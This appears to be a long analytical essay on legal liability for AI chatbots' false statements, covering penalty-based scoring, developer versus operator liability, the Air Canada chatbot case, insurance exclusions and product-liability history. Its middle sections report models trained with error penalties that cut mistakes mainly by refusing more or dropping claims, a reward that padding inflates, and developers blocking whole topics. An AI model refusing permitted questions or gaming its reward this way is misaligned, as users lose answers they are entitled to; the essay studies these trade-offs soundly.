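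They also tested whether such scoring would change which safeguards look worthwhile. Each of four leading models answered a question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of questions, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer judging only by accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard, but with a penalty of one point per error, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Because the check compares a model's answers only with each other, it improves the choice of when to decline but doesn't add to what the model knows.

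Choosing the penalty is still difficult under this proposal. According to the 2025 paper, the ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, but this is impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the user. Users also rarely state a confidence threshold, according to the Nature paper. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter summary of the argument, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that models can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer.

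### Do models act on a penalty?

Telling a model about a penalty often changes little. Wang and colleagues stated penalties of up to 100 points per error, and the models still answered nearly everything. When the researchers instead used each model's reported confidence to decide which answers to withhold, scores on the hardest test improved for all ten models. All ten still scored below zero, the score for answering nothing, because their reported confidence was too high. The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did decline more often as the penalty rose, but they too scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the safeguard.

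A high rate of refusal may also have little to do with the penalty. In Moon's tests of small open models with a stated threshold of 75%, adding one line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain" raised refusals from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the refusal rate by less than one percentage point. A developer worried about lawsuits could add a similar line in minutes, and its system would refuse far more often, whatever the risk of an error.

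*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports that explicit warnings of severe penalties did not stop leading models from answering, but that training with a point for a right answer, nothing for a refusal and a deduction for an error taught models to decline. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a single small model trained to follow whatever confidence threshold the user states. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model went from refusing about 19% of questions to refusing 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% that the highest threshold required. At those rates, out of 100 questions, right answers would fall from about 55 to 41 and wrong ones from about 26 to 10.

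He and colleagues also explain why an earlier attempt failed. The usual training method generates several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the spread of the scores. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones get −1, whether the penalty for an error is one point or nine. The model therefore cannot learn from the size of the penalty.

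Refusing is also easier to learn than answering correctly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for an error. Wrong answers fell steeply at the start of training, but accuracy hardly rose until later. In a second model, right answers to trivia questions eventually rose from 34% to 45%, and wrong ones fell from 66% to 29%. On the much harder SimpleQA questions, nearly all of the improvement came from refusing more often, as wrong answers fell from 71% to 13% while right answers slipped from 2.7% to 1.8%.

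In a long answer, a model can avoid errors by leaving out claims, which is harder to notice than a refusal. The same researchers rewarded a long answer only if every claim in it was supported. When the second model answered questions about a supplied document, its average answer shrank from 8.5 claims to 4.2, while the share of correct claims rose from 84% to 93%. The number of correct claims per answer therefore fell from about seven to about four. Other scoring rules encourage padding. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that one reward for supported claims rose as a model added true statements irrelevant to the question.

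### How a legal penalty differs

A developer can test a model on thousands of questions at once and train on the results. Lawsuits are rare by comparison, since most victims never sue, and by the time a claim arrives, the developer may have replaced the model that gave the answer. From a single large claim, the developer learns that one answer was wrong, but little about how often similar answers are wrong or which change would have prevented the error.

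Legal penalties also vary by topic. A wrong date for a medieval battle will rarely bring a claim, but a false accusation against a living person may. L could be close to zero for history and above 10 for questions about named people, so a developer would do best to set a separate threshold for each. Separate thresholds work well where legal risk follows harm, but poorly for public figures in the United States, where the actual malice rule can keep L low even when the harm is great.

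Finally, the penalty falls on the firm, not the model. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that defamation law will hold a model's creator liable when a defective design led to the false statement. The model's behaviour changes only if the developer turns the expected cost into training rewards, instructions or filters. Blocking every question about a person's criminal record takes much less work than verifying the answers, so a firm under pressure to act quickly may block them even at a penalty where checking is the best choice in the example.

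### Hedging

A hedge can reduce a developer's legal risk without making a false statement less misleading. If a man was never charged, "he may have been convicted of fraud" is as misleading as "he was convicted of fraud." But the developer can argue that the hedged version doesn't state a fact, as defamation requires, or that relying on it was unreasonable, which would defeat a negligent misrepresentation suit.

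Hedging can increase the number of false claims. At L = 3, the system in the example declines the 30 questions on which it is 70% confident. Suppose a hedge halves the legal cost of each error without putting users off. L then falls to 1.5 and the threshold to 60%, so the system answers those questions with a hedge, adding 21 true claims and 9 false ones. The value of verification also falls, from 0.80 to about 0.63 per question.

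Some hedges help users. If a calibrated system reports that it is 70% sure, someone settling a bet can accept the answer and someone about to take a drug can check it first. Reporting its confidence makes the system more honest, in the sense used earlier, but no more truthful. Kalai and colleagues note that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it gave only false answers, each with 0% confidence. They also warn that some users ignore statements of low confidence.

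A standing disclaimer gives users much less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) points out that general warnings tell people any answer may need checking without identifying which ones do. Such warnings cost the developer almost nothing, so they would be the cheapest response to a penalty if courts accepted them. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper on consumer protection law, doubts that they will always work, and quotes the US Federal Trade Commission's view that disclaimers "may not cure otherwise deceptive messages or practices". The less protection a disclaimer gives, the closer L stays to its full value, which in the example makes verification more attractive until L reaches 7/3.

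## Does it matter whether the developer, the operator or an insurer pays?

In the examples so far, the developer pays for its system's errors. Often, though, the person harmed deals with an operator, such as a hospital, law firm or airline, rather than the developer, and an insurer may cover either company. The developer can make the system more accurate, while the operator can check an answer before acting on it. A rule that makes only one of them pay may therefore give the other too little reason to prevent harm.

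### A surgeon who can check the answer

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a professional who uses an AI system to choose between a safe course and a risky one. Take a surgeon who can prescribe an established drug or operate. The operation is worth $4,000 to her, but for 30% of patients it would go wrong, doing the patient $20,000 of harm and costing her $4,000 in reputation. Operating on everyone would lose $3,200 per patient on average, so she should operate only if she first learns more about the patient. (The amounts come from an illustration that De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) give in a later version of the paper, with each unit read as $1,000.)

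The model has four steps:

1. The developer starts from a level of accuracy that everyone knows. It can pay to improve on that level, but nobody outside the company sees how much it spends. It then sets a price.
2. The surgeon decides whether to buy the system, which recommends operating or not. A sound answer is always right, while a hallucination is right half the time, by luck.
3. She can spend $200 on a check that exposes 80% of hallucinations.
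4. She chooses a treatment. If she operates and the patient comes to harm, the liable party pays the $20,000. She always pays if she operated against the system's advice.

If the surgeon is liable, she bears every cost of her choice, so she checks exactly when checking is worthwhile. With these numbers, she ignores the system if fewer than 14% of its answers are sound, checks its advice to operate if the share is between 14% and 89%, and trusts it above that. But the developer has no reason to improve the system, because it owes no damages and the surgeon, who can't see what it spends, wouldn't pay more if it spent more.

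If the developer is liable, the surgeon stops checking the system's advice, because following advice to operate earns her $4,000 and risks only her reputation. The developer now has a reason to invest in better advice, since each extra percentage point of sound answers saves it $30 in damages per patient. It still invests less than would be best, because it ignores what better advice is worth to the surgeon.

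The table shows the results of the model's formulas for four starting levels of accuracy. The net gain is the value of the operations minus the harm, the reputational damage and the costs of checking and investment.

| Sound answers at the start | Surgeon liable: her response | Patients harmed | Net gain per patient | Developer liable: sound answers after investment | Patients harmed | Net gain per patient |
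|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Checks | 2.4% | $196 | System not sold | 0% | $0 |
| 50% | Checks | 1.5% | $1,120 | 63% | 5.5% | $987 |
| 80% | Checks | 0.6% | $2,044 | 89% | 1.6% | $2,189 |
| 90% | Trusts it | 1.5% | $2,360 | 98% | 0.3% | $2,601 |

When half the answers are correct at the start, developer liability produces a more accurate system, but more patients are harmed because nobody catches the remaining errors. When 80% are correct at the start, developer liability still leaves more patients harmed, but it yields the larger net gain because the system is more accurate, the surgeon is spared the work of checking, and she no longer discards correct advice.

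Developer liability and operator liability do equally well when about 65% of answers are sound at the start. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that operator liability can do better only if checking is worthwhile and the system is good enough to use but not to trust without checking. Above some level of accuracy, developer liability always does better, so the best rule may change as the technology improves.

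### When developer liability keeps a system off the market

In the table's first row, the developer withdraws the system if it is liable. It expects the surgeon to follow the system's advice without checking it, so it would lose money on every sale and charges more than anyone will pay. If the surgeon were liable instead, they would buy the same system and check its advice.

Developer liability can reduce adoption through the price the developer charges. De Chiara and colleagues argue that it can also put professionals off for another reason, but this argument appears to be mistaken. In their account, a surgeon who cares a great deal about her reputation foresees that she won't check the system's output when somebody else pays the damages, so she might avoid a system that she would have used and checked if she were liable herself. But if buying the system and checking it is worthwhile for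 her when she pays the damages, doing the same is worth at least as much to her when the developer pays them, as long as the price and accuracy are unchanged. The conditions in the proof can hold together only if a check exposes more than 100% of hallucinations, which is impossible.

Other results in the paper are more robust. Improving the surgeon's ability to check can lead a liable developer to build a less accurate system, because the developer saves less by preventing errors that she would have caught. If she checked every recommendation to operate, an extra percentage point of sound answers would save the developer only $6 per patient instead of $30. A better starting technology can also reduce the total gain if it leads her to stop checking too early.

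One compromise is to make the developer pay only if the surgeon checked. This gives her a strong reason to check, but she may do so just to shift the blame, even when the system no longer needs checking. A court would also have to establish that she checked, and perhaps what she found. Once the system is so accurate that she stops checking, the developer owes nothing and has no reason to improve it further.

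Developer liability always does better when the risk is low enough that the professional would go ahead without advice. In the example, this means the operation goes wrong for fewer than one patient in six. The surgeon then makes the same choices under either rule, but only developer liability gives the developer a reason to invest.

The model assumes that a single developer captures the whole benefit through the price it charges and that everyone can pay. Real developers leave much of that benefit to users, so they would withdraw a system more readily than the model predicts.

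### If buyers could see accuracy

The trade-off arises because the developer's investment is hidden. De Chiara and colleagues show that if the surgeon could see the system's accuracy, operator liability would lead to the right amount of both investment and checking. She would pay more for a more accurate system, and the developer would build it to earn the higher price. Trustworthy published tests could therefore partly replace developer liability, though Kalai and colleagues found that the most common tests reward guessing.

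Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, study products such as guns and lawnmowers that can injure people other than the user, and assume that buyers can see how safe a product is. If users can pay for all the harm they cause, it is best to make them alone liable, because they will then take care and demand safe products. Users with few assets take too little care and demand too little safety. If all users are alike, the best rule makes each of them pay as much as they can and the manufacturer pay the rest.

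When users differ, that rule can drive the harmless ones away. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of its users, 99% cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. If the manufacturer isn't liable, everyone buys at $10, and the gain net of harm averages about $2.96 per person. If it is liable for harm that users can't pay for, it has to add the average harm of $3 to the price. At $13 the harmless users leave, so the price rises to $310 and only the harmful 1% still buy.

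The developer of a chatbot with a flat subscription could face the same problem if it had to pay for all the harm its users caused by acting on false answers. People who ask about recipes would pay a higher price to cover harm caused by those who ask about drug doses, and many would leave. Hay and Spier's manufacturers cannot tell their customers apart, but a chatbot developer can see what each user asks. It could block risky topics instead of raising everyone's price. This would spare the harmless users the increase, but careful people who ask about doses would lose useful answers.

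### Liability passed on through fees

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies a developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run customer chatbots. The developer first chooses how much to invest in safety, and the firms then negotiate their fees knowing what it chose. In the main version, only the firms pay for accidents. The developer still invests, because firms will pay more for a safer model, but it may invest too little because it receives only part of what they gain.

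In an appendix, Tsoy moves some of the accident costs to the developer. If the law only changes who pays the existing costs, investment and profits stay the same, because the developer raises its fees by the amount it now has to pay. De Chiara and colleagues find that who pays matters a great deal, largely because buyers in their model can't see the developer's investment. Tsoy also lets the developer and each firm bargain over how much the firm spends on safety, whereas the developer in De Chiara and colleagues' model has no contract that makes the surgeon check.

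Liability that adds new costs can raise or lower investment in safety. Tsoy separates avoidable accident costs, which fall as developers and firms invest in safety, from unavoidable costs, which do not. The incentive to invest is proportional to the avoidable cost multiplied by the margin, which is the most a customer would pay minus the unavoidable cost. Suppose the margin is 50 cents per sale and the avoidable cost is 2 cents. A liability rule that adds 1 cent of avoidable cost raises the incentive by half. A rule that adds 0.2 cents of avoidable cost and 10 cents of unavoidable cost reduces the margin to 40 cents and lowers the incentive by 12%.

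For false statements, the unavoidable part would include lawsuits filed even when the developer has done all it reasonably could. Tsoy's model covers small, frequent errors but not catastrophic ones.

### Terms of service and indemnities

Companies can also shift costs by contract. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) reports that many AI legal services include broad liability waivers in their terms and describe their products as "legal information" or "self-help" tools. It cites the terms of six services, including DoNotPay. If courts enforce such terms, the user bears the cost of bad advice, much as the surgeon does under operator liability. But the surgeon can expose most hallucinations for $200, while many people ask an AI system for legal help because they can't afford anyone who could check its answer.

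An indemnity moves the cost towards the developer. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over material that its AI software generates. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement, because Microsoft will pay if the software infringes. A promise to pay for false statements could also reassure customers, but the copyright promise does not protect an operator whose chatbot defames someone.

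### The airline that paid for its chatbot

The operator, Air Canada, paid in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The policy on another page of the website did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

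Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not produce them, so the tribunal did not decide whether better-prepared terms would have protected it.

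No developer took part in the case, and the decision does not include a description of how the chatbot worked. Unlike the surgeon, an airline can't check each answer first, because the customer reads it immediately. It would have to test the chatbot against its policies beforehand, restrict it to quoting them or remove it. An award of C$812 gives an airline little reason to do any of these unless many passengers have the same complaint. A year before the ruling, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. If the airline did correct the chatbot, Moffatt's complaint may have influenced that decision more than the judgment did.

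### Do insurers reward accuracy or refuse cover?

Insurance could preserve the developer's incentive to improve accuracy if premiums fell as accuracy rose. The earlier feature earns $1.0m a year. It causes $1.0m of harm a year without verification and $0.2m with it, and verification costs $0.3m. Suppose every victim recovers in full and the insurer adds 20% to expected claims to cover its own costs. If the insurer could measure accuracy, it would charge $1.2m without verification and $0.24m with it. The developer would then make $0.46m a year by verifying and lose $0.2m a year by not verifying.

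An insurer that can't measure accuracy has to charge the same premium whether or not the developer verifies. Verification would then cost the developer $0.3m and save it nothing, so the developer would not verify. The insurer would expect this and charge $1.2m, which is more than the feature earns, so offering cover would have the same effect as refusing it.

Amir and colleagues propose that insurers continuously monitor how well an AI legal service performs and set its premiums and deductibles accordingly. They point out that many of these services are young companies that can advise thousands of people but could pay only a fraction of the damages from a systematic error. Insurance would compensate those users, and the premium would give a company with few assets a financial reason to be accurate. But an insurer that covers many operators of the same model might receive all their claims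 at once after a systematic error, which gives it a reason to refuse cover even if it can measure average accuracy.

So far, insurers seem more ready to refuse cover than to set premiums by how accurate a system is. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports Erin Kenneally's claim that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally's company aims to give underwriters evidence about AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in saying they lack it. But Hinton also reports that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents, which suggests that insurers will learn little about AI risk from the security checks they already know.

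*Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions have spread through two kinds of policy that matter for false statements. Commercial general liability insurance covers many injury claims and usually some defamation claims, while errors and omissions insurance covers bad professional work. In July 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risk. By August, there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, and no admitted (state-licensed) insurer offered replacement cover, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). One widely used exclusion from ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was on thousands of general liability policies by September, according to *ISO's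 generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

Thousands of policies is a small number for a country with millions of businesses. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies do not mention AI. Whether they cover a false statement may therefore become clear only when somebody claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, also expects disputes over the new exclusions. An operator that doesn't know whether it is covered can't easily work out what a chatbot's errors will cost it.

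Insurance exclusions affect small and large firms differently. A large developer without insurance pays its own claims, and in the example it would still verify the $1.0m feature. The start-up described earlier has only $0.25m that a court could take, so it would leave the feature online and unchecked. Lack of insurance would push it out of the market only if its customers, its investors or the law required cover it couldn't buy. A hospital might reasonably require cover, since it could otherwise end up paying for the start-up's errors. Suppliers can also refuse to deal with risky customers, as some did in the medical implant market.

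Compulsory insurance would work better if insurers could measure accuracy, because the start-up would then face the same premiums as a large developer and would verify the feature. The counts of exclusions show that some insurers have declined this business, but not whether any firm has withdrawn or improved a chatbot as a result.

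## What happened when liability rose in other industries?

Manufacturers have faced product liability for much longer than AI developers, and economists have studied how they responded. Most of these studies measure patents, new products or research spending, because injuries are hard to trace to a change in the law. So they are better evidence on whether liability reduces the number of new products than on whether it makes products safer. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo wrote three of the main studies, all on medical devices, so much of the evidence comes from one industry.

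Some of the studies measure the threat of lawsuits and others measure actual lawsuits. A firm that expects to pay for future injuries has a reason to make its product safer now, but a firm already in court has to defend the product it sold, which can make it slower to change the design.

### Liability costs and research spending

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied U.S. manufacturing firms, using liability insurance costs in the mid-1980s to measure how much liability each firm expected. Firms with higher liability costs generally did more research. At average liability costs, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by an estimated 15%, for example from 4.0% to 4.6%. At very high liability costs, the effect on innovation turned negative. Liability was more closely linked to research on products than to research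 on production methods, which makes sense if firms were responding to design defect claims.

The study compares different firms rather than the same firms before and after a change in the law, so part of the 15% may reflect the effect of research on liability. Firms that do a lot of research sell novel products, which may attract more lawsuits. Viscusi reports that industries with rapid technological change had high liability costs relative to sales, and he thinks courts are biased against unfamiliar risks. In one experiment, he asked state judges to choose between two drugs on a company's behalf. The old drug killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new drug was one in 150,000, but its true risk was uncertain. Fifty-seven percent of the judges chose the old drug, although it was probably more dangerous.

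Viscusi accepts that cause and effect are hard to separate here. A bias against novelty would make research and liability costs rise together, so it is less able to explain the negative effect at very high costs.

### Doctors who buy safer devices

Reducing liability can also reduce innovation. Many US states cap compensation for pain, suffering and other non-financial losses. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2016), Galasso and Luo studied changes to these caps in 25 states between 1985 and 2005. Inventors in states with a cap applied for about 14% fewer medical device patents than the state's own record and the national trend would predict. In a typical state, that was about four fewer applications a year out of 28.

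Galasso and Luo attribute the fall in patents to changes in doctors' demand for devices. In their model, a doctor values a device at its benefit to the patient minus the cost of the lawsuits she expects from using it. Suppose an old device has a benefit of 10 and an expected lawsuit cost of 3, so it is worth 7. A safer new device with a benefit of 9 and a lawsuit cost of 1 is worth 8, so she switches to it. If a cap cuts all lawsuit costs by three-quarters, the old device is worth 9.25 and the safer one 8.75, so she keeps the old one. But the cap also makes her more willing to use a risky device with a large benefit, since one with a benefit of 12 and a lawsuit cost of 6 rises in value from 6 to 10.5. Caps can therefore raise or lower overall demand for new devices, and the fall in patents suggests that they reduced demand for safer devices more than they increased demand for risky ones.

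The details mostly fit this explanation. Patenting fell most in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and barely fell in dentistry and optics. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not fall, so a general slump in the states with caps probably did not cause the decline.

Galasso and Luo assume that the caps affected manufacturers only through doctors, because federal law blocked state claims over devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed. But their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), notes that the Supreme Court did not settle this question until 2008, and then only for devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Some of the 14% fall may therefore reflect lower liability for the manufacturers themselves. Still, the fall came mainly from inventors who lived in the states with caps, many of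 them practising doctors. A manufacturer that sells nationwide can be sued in any state, so its own liability would not produce such a local pattern.

### Suppliers that left the implant market

In the 1980s, the American company Vitek was the leading maker of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons then found that its implants were breaking up and damaging bone, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Its patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that 1,605 patients and spouses took part in 651 lawsuits. DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from the jaw implants. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40m.

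DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, and other large suppliers also left. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Suppliers gave up little revenue by leaving, since the market for implant polymers was worth about 0.005% of what they earned from other industries.

Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why suppliers did not just raise their prices. Suppose the most that any implant maker would pay for a unit of polymer is $1, and demand falls evenly as the price rises. Without liability, a supplier that can make the polymer at almost no cost charges 50 cents and sells to half the potential buyers. If liability adds 40 cents of expected legal costs per unit, the supplier charges 70 cents and sells to 30% of them. Once expected legal costs pass $1 per unit, no buyer will pay enough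 to cover them, and the supplier leaves the market.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants because the failures of those implants might themselves have discouraged inventors. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. After that, each category of implant had 0.56 fewer patents a year than it otherwise would have, a fall of 36%. The version published in 2022 describes the effect as "large and negative".

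A comparison with foreign firms makes it less likely that American implant makers cut back mainly because they feared being sued themselves. Both groups faced US product liability when they sold in the United States, but foreign firms could more easily buy materials elsewhere, and American firms' implant patenting fell relative to theirs. The suppliers' own research on polymers did not decline.

In 1998, Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempts suppliers of raw materials and components for implants from liability unless they helped to design, test or produce the implant, or their own material was defective. Within four or five years, implant patenting had returned to its old level relative to other devices. It did not rise above that level, so the inventions missing from the earlier years were probably lost rather than delayed. The Act may not explain all of the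 recovery, because implant makers had also looked for new materials and offered suppliers insurance and indemnities. Galasso and Luo estimate the loss at $4.1bn a year or more, but this does not fully account for the injuries that the missing devices might have caused.

### Device makers during a lawsuit

Galasso and Luo studied firms that made the allegedly defective products themselves, in a 2024 working paper published in a journal in 2026. They followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen faced 37 mass lawsuits in total, which combined 215,483 individual cases.

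In years without a lawsuit, these defendants applied to the FDA to sell at least one new product in an affected category 37% of the time. During a lawsuit, the rate fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. The rate for other firms that sold the same type of device fell about half as much. The defendants did not cut back in closely related categories. A typical lawsuit lasted seven years, and the defendants' applications recovered from about the second year after it ended.

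The firms kept inventing during this time and filed more safety-related patents than before, but they launched fewer new products. Launches fell soon after a lawsuit began and stayed low until it ended, whether it was short or long. This suggests that the litigation delayed launches, rather than the time needed for engineering. A redesign can help plaintiffs argue that the original product was defective, and lawyers advise firms to think carefully before changing a product during a case. Ben-Shahar's manufacturers delay recalls for a similar reason.

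The slowdown may be smaller than 40%. When Galasso and Luo compared only very similar devices from the same firm in the same year, the estimate halved and was only weakly significant. But two methods that used changes in regulation to isolate the effect of lawsuits produced larger estimates. After the Supreme Court's 2008 ruling, lawsuits over devices that had passed the strictest review became rarer, and the remaining lawsuits were no longer associated with fewer new products. Galasso and Luo suggest that these lawsuits were more often about manufacturing faults than design. Claims against chatbots are mostly about design, so the lawsuits before the ruling are a better guide to how developers might respond.

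### Did injuries fall?

Devices that firms introduced during or after a lawsuit had fewer reported problems than earlier ones, and a smaller share of the reports involved injury or death. This is some of the most direct evidence that liability makes products safer, but Galasso and Luo do not know how many patients used each device, so they cannot calculate an injury rate. Doctors may also have stopped using these types of device on their sickest patients.

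Evidence from whole states points the other way. Viscusi describes a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, which found that states that limited liability had fewer accidental deaths, not counting road accidents, with an estimated 24,000 fewer between 1981 and 2000. Viscusi's conclusion that less liability makes people safer seems too strong, because a state's death rate does not show which products changed, if any did. In his own comparison of states with and without punitive damages, he found no significant difference in chemical accidents, deaths from medical errors or accidental deaths overall. This result is not surprising, because punitive awards are so unpredictable, and it is weak evidence about ordinary compensation.

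### Childhood vaccines

Critics of product liability often cite childhood vaccines as a useful product that lawsuits drove off the market. Viscusi reports that ten of the thirteen companies that made them stopped, and he blames liability. That is plausible, because manufacturers are not paid for much of the benefit their vaccines provide. But low prices or competition from larger producers could also have driven companies out, and Viscusi's count does not separate these causes from liability.

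The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 limits manufacturers' liability and compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A tax on vaccine sales funds part of the compensation. Injured people must apply for compensation first, but they can reject the award and sue the manufacturer, according to the LSU Law Center's *The Vaccine Compensation Act*.

Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, found that policies to increase the use of existing vaccines were associated with 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new ones. Healthcare Economist, a blog, lists the three policies she studied. Only one, the 1986 compensation scheme, reduced vaccine makers' liability. The others increased demand by recommending hepatitis B vaccination for all infants and by making flu vaccines free for people on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme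 mainly for older people. Her results show that vaccine makers respond to expected profits, which lower liability can raise, but not how much of the increase in trials came from the 1986 scheme.

In an earlier draft, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, Finkelstein found an increase in clinical trials but none in patents or earlier-stage research. The companies seem to have developed vaccine candidates they already had. Device makers facing lawsuits also changed their launches more than their inventions, so profits and lawsuits may affect launches sooner than they affect research.

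### Small aircraft

Liability insurance for small private planes eventually averaged $100,000 per plane produced, according to Viscusi. Cessna stopped making them, and Beech almost did. Victims or their families sued the manufacturer after 90% of crashes, although pilot error caused 85% of them. If both figures are right, at least three-quarters of crashes were the pilot's fault and still led to a lawsuit against the manufacturer. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to leave the market and less reason to improve their planes, since a better design prevents only some of the lawsuits.

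However, the figure of $100,000 probably exaggerates how much liability discouraged production, because insurance also has to cover planes sold years ago. Suppose claims over those older planes cost a manufacturer $100m a year. That comes to $10,000 per new plane if it sells 10,000 that year, but $100,000 if a recession cuts sales to 1,000. The cost per plane then rises because production has fallen, and stopping production altogether would not end the old claims.

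The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for small planes 18 years after they were sold. This immediately protected manufacturers from claims over their oldest planes, but they could still be sued if a plane sold in 1995 crashed before 2013. Lower liability for new planes would therefore hardly explain any quick recovery in production, although the relief on older planes may have left manufacturers with more money to restart production.

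Viscusi also reports that small-plane accidents became less common while liability costs rose sharply. Lawsuits probably didn't cause this decline by making new planes safer, because manufacturers were building so few and pilots kept flying old ones.

### From devices to software

Liability was more likely to lead to safer products when its cost was small compared with what the product earned. DuPont could not have charged implant makers enough for its polymer to cover its legal costs. The drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5m in one year successfully defending four lawsuits over a contraceptive device, the Copper-7. The device had annual sales of only $11m, and Searle discontinued it. An AI developer can quickly change how its chatbot answers questions about named people, but it may still earn too little from those answers to pay its lawyers, even if it wins every case.

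The effect also depended on whether the firm being sued could make the product safer. Device makers could improve their designs and doctors could choose safer devices, but DuPont could only decide whether to sell its polymer. A developer that runs its own chatbot is more like a device maker, while one that supplies a model to hundreds of start-ups is closer to DuPont. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where large suppliers might stop supplying small customers that could go bankrupt. However, a developer that runs the model on its own servers could block risky topics without dropping the customer.

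Software developers are less likely than device makers to go a long time without releasing new products during lawsuits. A device maker needs the FDA's permission to sell a new design, while a developer can add a filter the same day. The longer the developer waits, the more false statements the system may make and the more people may have a reason to sue. Developers may still worry that a correction will look like an admission of fault, but they update their systems so often that one more change would attract less attention than a new device design would.

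The same speed makes withdrawal easier, since a developer can block a topic much faster than it can make the answers accurate. It can also restore the feature quickly, whereas implant patenting took more than a decade to recover after 1990. AI features are therefore likely to be withdrawn more often than medical devices, but for shorter periods, at least where the feature earns enough to be worth restoring.

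Firms also face few lawsuits if nobody outside the company knows about the harm. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept 5.8 million reports of device problems out of its public database. Galasso and Luo found that only public reports made lawsuits more likely. A chatbot's false answers are usually just as hidden. The developer may be able to correct an error in a day, but it has little legal reason to do so until somebody notices.

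## What happened when other sellers of information became liable?

Credit ratings, job references and aeronautical charts are statements people rely on, like a chatbot's answers. The businesses that supply them can respond to liability by rechecking a statement, weakening it or no longer making it.

### Ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

A credit rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to default, from AAA for the least likely to D for a bond already in default. Grades of BBB− and above are investment grade, and lower ones are speculative. The borrower usually pays for the rating. Before 2010, agencies successfully argued that the First Amendment protected their ratings as opinions, so an investor who sued had to prove actual malice, as a public figure does in a defamation case. This defence stopped most lawsuits before trial.

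In July 2010, after many highly rated mortgage securities had collapsed, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. Investors could now sue a credit rating agency by alleging that it had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. The Act also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to punish agencies, so we cannot attribute its effects to private lawsuits alone.

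Both kinds of penalty fall mainly on ratings that are too high. Investors who lose money when a bond rated A defaults may sue the agency, but hardly anybody will sue because a bond was rated BB and the borrower repaid it. An agency can therefore protect itself by investigating more carefully or simply by giving lower ratings.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) tested which the agencies did by comparing 18,606 rating announcements from January 2006 to July 2010 with 8,019 from the following 22 months. All the announcements concerned bonds of non-financial US companies, and the paper adjusted for differences in the companies' finances. It also looked separately at industries where Fitch, the smallest of the three main agencies, had little market share. Moody's and S&P face less competition there, so they have more future business to lose if their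 reputations suffer.

| Change after the Act | All industries | Industries where Fitch was weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative rating | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times as high | 8.21 times as high |
| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | From 1.02% to 0.65% | From 1.49% to 0.40% |
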